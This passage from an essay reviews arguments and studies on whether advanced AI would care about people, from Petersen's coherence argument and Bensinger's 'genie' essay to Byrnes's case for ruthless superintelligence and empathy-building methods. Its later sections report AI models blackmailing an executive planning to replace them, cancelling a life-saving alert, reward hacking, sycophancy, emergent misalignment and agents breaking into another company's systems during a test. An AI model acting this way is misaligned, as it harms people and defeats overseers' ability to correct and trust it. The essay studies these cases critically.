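3. Learning needs a standard. If the standard were another goal, that would be the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence instead, which means fitting possible goals and beliefs together with as little conflict as possible.
4. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same purpose.
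5. The same connection runs backwards. The machine inherited its purpose from its designers, so it should interpret its goal in the light of theirs, and they presumably wanted useful paperclips.
6. The designers' purposes are connected to other people's in the same way. A machine that tries to make everyone's goals cohere is reasoning ethically.

Petersen is right that the calculation about Clip depends on what counts as a paperclip. If a paperclip counts only when somebody might use it, Clip has a reason to keep office workers alive. Petersen also has a good answer to the claim that all learning about goals must serve some further goal. When Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it. But "happiness" is so vague that he was also partly working out what he wanted.

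The step from the machine's purpose to its designers' purposes is much weaker. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, yet they can use contraception without being incoherent. Clip could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips and regard this as a fact about its history. Petersen might answer that people already have definite desires, while his machine is still finding out what it wants. That would help if the machine treated its designers' intentions as evidence about its own goal, but whether it did would depend on how they had built it, not just on how intelligent it was.

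Coherence also doesn't determine whose goals the machine must include. Petersen acknowledges Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could try to maximise suffering. He hopes to get further than Korsgaard by arguing, as Parfit did, that the lines between persons are blurred. But a machine could believe this and still give no weight to the goals of creatures outside its own project.

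Petersen gives his conclusion only about a 30% chance of being right, because every step of the argument has to hold. Five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, would all be right only about 33% of the time. He concedes that the argument might not apply to a machine with a simple goal. If engineers could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, the machine would have nothing to work out about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

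### What people expect from clever machines

Many people seem to expect smarter machines to be kinder. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with a stated total of 3,895 participants, mostly British, though the listed samples add up to 3,913. In several studies, participants read about a machine called OmegaAI or a man called Tom and rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous it or he would be.

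In one study, 695 people read that experts had found the machine or the man to be very high or very low in intelligence or morality. Those who read that intelligence was very high expected more morality than those who read that it was very low. In another study, 739 people rated the machine, OmegaAI, or the man, Tom, before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased one of the two traits. An increase in intelligence raised the morality ratings, more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

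To check whether people meant only that a clever machine would know more about morality, Myers and Everett told participants in their later studies that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. They then asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. Participants expected greater intelligence to increase both. The effect on competence was larger, but the effect on motivation was still substantial. In one of these studies, participants expected intelligence to increase motivation more for OmegaAI than for Tom (standardised effects of 1.07 and 0.56).

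Part of this effect may arise because the comparison began with a machine of very low intelligence. Such a machine might be unable to recognise harm, so people could reasonably say that it wasn't concerned to avoid it. Some participants may also have assumed that the makers of an advanced AI would design it to behave well. These explanations would make the inference more sensible, but they would not show that intelligence itself brings good motives.

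In the last study, 365 people said directly how much a great increase in intelligence would change OmegaAI or Tom. On average, they expected it to make either one more trustworthy but also more dangerous. Results on danger varied across the nine studies, perhaps because people expected a more intelligent machine to have better intentions but also to be able to do more harm. Participants in the last study who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect a smaller increase in danger. Myers and Everett worry that people who expect intelligence to bring moral motivation may see less need for work on AI safety.

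## Whether training would make an advanced AI care about people

Developers can shape an AI's motives through training, and most try to make it helpful and kind. So an advanced AI might care about people even if intelligence alone would never have made it care. How likely that is depends on what motives training gives the AI, and on whether they last as it becomes more capable.

### A genie that understands the wish

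Rob Bensinger, who wrote on LessWrong, answered a common reason for optimism in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). Suppose someone asks a superintelligence to make people happy, and it drugs everyone into a stupor. An optimist will say that this could never happen, because a machine too stupid to understand the request would be too stupid to be dangerous. Bensinger thought the machine might understand the request perfectly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

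1. An AI acts on the goal that its programmers actually gave it, which may not be the goal they had in mind.
2. A superintelligence would see the difference, and could predict how horrified its programmers would be.
3. It would correct the difference only if its present goal gave it a reason to, just as Clip would keep its goal unless changing it led to more paperclips.
4. So the programmers have to make the AI care about what they meant before it becomes too powerful to correct.
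5. They can't ask the superintelligence how to do this, because it doesn't exist yet.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher whose views Bensinger was criticising, replied that this missed his point. If an AI thought it was making people happy while all of them begged it to stop, its reasoning would be badly flawed. Loosemore saw no reason to expect the flaw to affect only its ideas about happiness. A machine that reasoned so badly would probably also make mistakes when people tried to unplug it.

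Loosemore's objection works against an AI that believes people wanted the drugs, but Bensinger's AI doesn't believe this. If its goal is a high level of some chemical in people's brains, it can learn from their protests what they want, but not how to raise the level. It would contradict itself only if it were trying to do what they want.

Language models have since changed part of the dispute. To Bensinger, programming an AI to understand "Be friendly" had looked at least as hard as programming it to be friendly. Today an ordinary chatbot can explain why drugging everyone is a bad way to make them happy. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that people who worried about AI had expected this to be much harder, and that they should now be more optimistic. Bensinger, Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making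 it care.

The title of Bensinger's essay supports them, but Barnett's argument still weakens the fifth step. Language models came to understand a good deal about human values while they were too weak to resist correction, and developers already use this understanding. In a method that the AI company Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developers then train it on the results. The model already has an idea of kindness, so the developers need to get it to act on that idea rather than define kindness in code. This can still go wrong, because training rewards answers that look kind to the judge, and a system might learn to produce them without caring about anyone. Bensinger showed that an AI could understand people without caring about them, but he didn't show how often training would produce such an AI.

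### Searching and copying

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks it would be the normal result. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its purposes, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences by itself, would not do it by luck. Something has to explain how it finds the few actions that work.
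2. Only two explanations are realistic. The AI may search for actions that bring about something it wants, or it may copy what skilled people would do.
3. Searching is ruthless by default, because a search picks whatever scores best.
4. Copying is not ruthless by default, because most people aren't ruthless. Language models get nearly all their abilities this way, by learning to predict human writing.
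5. But copying can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. Humanity itself got from the Stone Age to modern science with nobody to copy, and did it by searching for what worked.
6. So a superintelligence will have to rely on searching, whether it develops out of language models or replaces them. It will be ruthless unless someone discovers how to prevent this.

The third step has the most evidence behind it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for its results, and the system often earns the reward in a way they didn't intend. In an example the AI company DeepMind described in 2020, a simulated robot was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. It earned points for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block upside down. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to exploit kinder-sounding objectives in the same way. An AI rewarded when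 someone is happy might drug that person, and an AI punished for lying might learn only that getting caught is bad.

People seem to be a counterexample, since they search for ways to get what they want and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolved in humans. To show that people's concern for others isn't just a way of getting on with them, he imagines Alice, a retired hospice nurse, snowed in with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know whether Alice comforts her daughter, ignores her or torments her out of curiosity. He predicts that more than nine in ten people in Alice's position would comfort the daughter. If he is right, a mind that is good at planning can also care about others, but something besides planning has to make it care. Nobody yet knows how to give a machine the equivalent of Alice's instincts, though Byrnes is working on it and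 thinks it can probably be done.

The second step is weaker. When a commenter asked how he knew there were only two explanations, he said that if another approach looked likely to lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. This is reasonable but not conclusive. It also leaves out the most important case, a mixture of the two. Developers already train language models on human writing and then reward them for results.

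### Whether the human part would last

Several commenters thought that such a mixture could produce an AI that pursued goals well and still had human concerns. Medical school makes a kind student much more effective without necessarily making her less kind. One commenter put the chance of getting "nice AIs" above 50% if developers kept training the system's character, but was more nervous about superintelligence.

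Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Developers seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then open it to see whether the models have invented new sciences as humans did. To succeed, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and would need some test to separate the good ones from the bad, or their mistakes would pile up. Byrnes says such a test amounts to an objective, and that over the centuries, what the models learned from human writing "gets diluted away" in favour of pursuing it.

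To illustrate how this might happen with invented numbers, suppose an AI starts with 100 units of training on human writing and adds 100 units each year from its own discoveries. Human writing makes up a tenth of its training after nine years and a hundredth after 99. But suppose the developers devote 10 of the 100 units added each year to training the AI's character. Character training will then approach a tenth of the total and stay there, however long the AI keeps learning. Under an arrangement like this, which one of the commenters suggested, human influence need not shrink to nothing.

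However, character training may not have a tenth of the influence just because it makes up a tenth of the training. An AI that was already good at searching might mainly learn how to pass the character training.

The commenters' best reply was that people interpret new experiences in light of what they already value. A nurse who hears about a new drug thinks about which of her patients it would help, and so becomes better at caring for them. An AI that began with real concern for people might choose what to learn in the same way. Its concern would then shape each new stage of learning instead of being diluted by new data. This would work only if the concern was real at the start and the AI had some control over what it learned.

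Another commenter thought that close observation would keep an AI honest. The commenter reasoned that people are good at reading one another, so someone who only pretends to love his friends will probably lose them, and that developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends can watch each other. This resembles Frank's argument about Anna and Karl. Byrnes answered that pretending tires most people because they aren't sociopaths, and that a clever AI could consider what its observers were looking for. He added that if developers found signs of scheming inside an AI and trained it until the signs disappeared, they might only have taught it to hide them.

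Byrnes described two outcomes that would make him doubt his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI only by rewarding results, without any human writing, and it did not turn out psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a language model went through so much of this training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still behaved well. These are good tests because they would separate the effects of searching from those of copying. Today's chatbots all began with human writing, so their good behaviour does not separate the two.

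### Values as a filter

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, thinks that language models can't be indifferent in the way that Clip is. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent in the real world has far more possible courses of action than it could ever examine. Even in chess, with about 30 moves available on each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88.
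2. So it has to ignore almost all of them from the start and consider only what is relevant. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.
3. Values decide what is relevant. A thirsty animal notices water.
4. Language models learned what is relevant from human writing, which contains human values as well as human knowledge.
5. So a language model's knowledge doesn't come separately from its values. If someone asked it to design the most productive paperclip factory, it would never propose using human bodies as raw material, because nothing people write makes that a plausible next step.
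6. An AI that developers forced to pursue a single goal would lose this filter, and would be overwhelmed by possibilities.

This is a fair description of how a chatbot usually behaves, and it explains why a chatbot is not much like Clip. But Heylighen's chess example counts against the last step of the argument. Programs that easily beat the best human players don't examine 10^88 sequences. Some of them learned which moves deserved attention by playing against themselves, with no goal except winning. An agent needs a filter, but the filter doesn't have to contain human values. A burglar walking down a street notices alarms and open windows, and Clip could similarly learn to notice whatever affects the supply of steel.

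Human writing also includes war plans, fraud and descriptions of many murders. Heylighen accepts that developers must train models to refuse requests for help with making bombs or writing blackmail notes, and that users sometimes get round this training. Models would not need this training if they had absorbed only people's better values.

He mentions that AI systems have recently proved and disproved mathematical conjectures. A computer can often check a proof, so developers can reward a system for finding one. These results therefore don't necessarily refute Byrnes's claim that copying people can't lead to much that is new. If language models make great discoveries through this kind of training, they will do so partly by searching, which is what worries Byrnes.

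### What current systems show

Language models do very well on tests of cognitive empathy. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which ask, for example, what someone in a given situation probably feels or how they could best handle it. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. These results support Shminux's 2013 suggestion that a machine might read human emotion better than most humans do, but a system that meant to exploit people would score just as well.

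Earlier models seemed to use this ability less reliably when nobody prompted them. In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories such as one in which Mary takes a tube of crisps to the till, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o, then a leading model, almost always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it correctly predicted what she would do next only about half the time. This somewhat resembles the behaviour of the psychopathic prisoners who took another's viewpoint only when a task required it. Newer models may well do better, but a model that always took account of what Mary knew might still not care whether she ate the crisps.

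An AI's tone is also poor evidence of whether it cares about people. In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that people rate comforting messages written by AI highly, but think less of them when they learn that an AI wrote them. They also describe how a developer can make an AI companion seem cold with a few written instructions, such as keeping its answers short and not naming the user's feelings. The model can still detect distress as well as before. A hospital could give a kind doctor the same instructions, so a cold tone doesn't show that the model lacks concern.

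Training can also reward an AI for telling people what they want to hear, which is easily mistaken for concern. Fabes and colleagues describe research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that five AI assistants tended to agree with what users already believed. People who rated the assistants' answers sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to an accurate one. Someone who cared about a man's welfare would tell him that his business plan was going to ruin him, but a system trained to earn his approval might praise the plan.

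A more direct test is whether a model will harm someone to get its way. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put 16 leading models in charge of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, and many models tried to blackmail him. In a more extreme scenario, he was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most models cancelled the alert that would have saved him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals, and some models may have suspected that the situation wasn't real. So we can't infer from the results how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But they show that a model can be polite and helpful in conversation without caring about people enough to avoid harming them when it or its goals are threatened.

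In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that good conduct can also disappear after very little training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't warn them. Nothing in the examples mentioned ethics or harming people. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to a set of open questions unrelated to code were malicious, such as claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the apparent bad intent in the examples, rather than the flawed code itself, seems to have changed the model.

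This result partly supports Heylighen. The model's values were connected, and training it in one kind of bad behaviour brought out others, perhaps because in human writing the same sort of character does them all. But the model could still write code and hold a conversation, so its values had changed much more than its intelligence. In a later study, researchers at OpenAI restored the good behaviour of such a model with a few hundred harmless examples. Neither study shows whether its model cared about anyone at any stage, because a model's behaviour might change without any change in its concern for others, as an actor's does when he switches from playing a nurse to playing a murderer.

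The most serious evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test was scored. This looks more like the robot that turned over the red block than like malice. Heylighen's argument would lead one to expect human values to filter out harmful steps, but the break-in suggests that they did not filter out every one. Still, it isn't a clean test of whether the agents care about people, because they might care and still fail to realise that a break-in would hurt anyone.

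A mostly good record would not prove that a system cares, either. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), warns against assuming that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time is 95% good. A system may treat people well because it cares about them, because it is copying people who do, or because good behaviour earns rewards. These motives could produce the same conduct today but very different conduct once the system had more power. Likewise, cruel behaviour in 5% of tests doesn't show that an AI is secretly cruel the rest of the time.

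### Why a language model is not a psychopath

People often compare AI systems that talk about feelings to psychopaths. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that an AI's empathy will always be an imitation, like a psychopath's, because a machine has no central nervous system and can't know what suffering is. He thinks an AI might therefore abandon any ethical commitment within a single processing cycle. But psychopaths have central nervous systems, so having one is not enough to make someone care. Like Pearce, Stewart too quickly assumes that anyone who knows what suffering is like will be moved by it.

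Fabes and colleagues use the comparison more carefully. They cite Blair's evidence that people with psychopathic traits can know what others feel but respond to it only weakly, which shows that the two abilities are separable in a human brain. But Fabes and colleagues think a language model has no emotional machinery at all, not even the blunted kind that psychopaths have. Research on psychopaths therefore can't show what happens inside a language model.

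An AI that is indifferent to people might therefore behave differently from a psychopath. A psychopath still gets hungry, bored and angry. The prisoners with low anxiety who refused money in the ultimatum game seem to have done so out of anger, but a machine need not have any comparable motive. A psychopath usually cheats people to get money, sex or status, whereas an AI might cheat them to help finish a task. Meffert's offenders also had a capacity for empathy that an instruction could bring out, and a machine may have no such capacity.

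Comparing AI to psychopaths can make it seem less dangerous as well as more. Many of the psychopaths that researchers study are impulsive and have ended up in prison, whereas Byrnes's ruthless superintelligence would be patient and might be too powerful for anyone to lock up. He calls it a sociopath because of how it would treat people, and his argument doesn't require it to resemble human sociopaths in any other way.

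Fabes and colleagues base their claim about emotional machinery on how language models work, not on an experiment that looked for something in them that functioned as a feeling. Even if they are right, the claim doesn't settle whether a machine could care. The doctor who treated the torture victim was deeply concerned while feeling very little, and Mercy need not feel anything.

### Building concern in

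Some researchers hope to give machines something like empathy by making them represent other people the way they represent themselves. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) call their method self-other overlap. They gave language models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about the model and one about a man called Bob, and adjusted each model to make its internal activity more similar for the two.

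They then tested the models with a story about a burglary. Bob wants to steal a valuable object but doesn't know which of two rooms it is in. The model knows, and its goal is to stop him from taking it. When Bob asks, the model can tell him the truth or send him to the wrong room. The smallest model deceived him 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% afterwards. The two larger models always deceived him before the training, and did so 9.3% and 2.7% of the time afterwards.

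The training made the models much more honest, but in this story their honesty helped a burglar. Someone who cared about the owner might have lied. The models may also have become worse at separating Bob's point of view from their own. If a model answered as though it were the one looking for the valuable object, it would name the right room without trying to be honest. An AI that wanted paperclips and confused its own wants with other people's might even conclude that everyone wanted them.

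Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, object that self-other overlap relies mostly on intuition and works only if researchers correctly identify which activity inside a model represents itself and which represents others. Their own program uses what it has learned about acting to work out which things around it are agents and what they are trying to do. It first learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, then watched a second program try to reach one edge of the grid while a decoy moved at random. After 35 rounds of training, its imitation was far better than random movement and nearly as good as the second program's own behavior.

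This is only better prediction, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge as much by calling the task purely epistemic. They hope that a later version will combine its own goals with those of the agents it observes, and so tend to care about those agents. But somebody would have to choose the rule for combining the goals, and that rule could give the other agents' goals a lot of weight or none.

In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for something similar in very small neural networks. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Wyrick's networks learned a game called Frog and Toad, and under some conditions they developed shared patterns for their own distress and the other player's. Wyrick reports that these patterns supported cooperation. But the game was designed to encourage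 cooperation, so the networks may have learned to help only because helping was the right answer. The result would be more impressive if they kept helping in a game where they gained nothing from it.

Another approach puts concern into the goal directly. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built simple agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Active inference is a theory on which agents act to reduce a quantity called expected free energy, which in these games works like an expected cost. Each agent chooses the action with the lowest value of

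G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

where G_self is the cost it expects for itself and G_other the cost it expects for its partner. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner counts.

In this version of the game, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose an agent is sure that its partner will cooperate. By cooperating too, it gives up 2 points and its partner gains 3, which is worthwhile if 3λ is more than 2(1 − λ), so λ has to be above 0.4. If the agent is sure that its partner will defect, it gives up 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 4, so λ only has to be above 0.2.

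Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent over 100 rounds:

| Both players | Rounds in which both cooperated | Rounds in which both defected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (λ = 0) | 0% | 100% |
| Self-interested, but learning to predict each other better (λ = 0) | 0% | 96% |
| Learning to predict each other, with concern (λ = 0.6) | 95% | 0% |

Better prediction did not make the self-interested agents cooperate, but concern did. This clearly illustrates the difference between prediction and concern, but it is a weak test because the agents looked only one move ahead. Over a single move, a self-interested agent (λ = 0) always earns more by defecting, whatever it predicts its partner will do.

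The agents with concern were also easy to exploit. At λ = 0.6, an agent cooperates even with a partner it expects to defect, and against self-interested partners these agents earned about 5 fewer points per round. Designers could make an agent's concern depend on how its partner behaved, which would protect it from cheats but leave out anyone with nothing to offer in return, such as Jane's cow. The greater difficulty is that Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model, and nobody knows which of them, if any, serve the same function as λ.

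Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested at a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Hinton wants AI to care about people, not just to predict better, and like Byrnes he takes evolution as proof that this is possible. But he admitted that he didn't know how to do it. Mothers also tend to favour their own children over other people's, and they often overrule a child for its own good, which adults might not want an AI to do to them.

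An AI could care about people and still treat them badly. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives several examples of an AI that cares a little about people getting what they want. It might grant every wish, including one for the end of the world. It might keep people apart so that they couldn't hurt one another, or preserve humanity after editing it to suit its own tastes. It might count worms as people and build them a paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes, and they think an AI would be unlikely to care about us even this much.

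Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers would not need to list everything people value. In principle, an AI could want to do what people mean and let them correct it when they had made a mistake. It would have the motive that Bensinger's genie lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current methods can produce such an AI, because developers train these systems without being able to read off the goals that result. That doubt is reasonable, but the same uncertainty applies equally to confident predictions that training will produce a ruthless AI.
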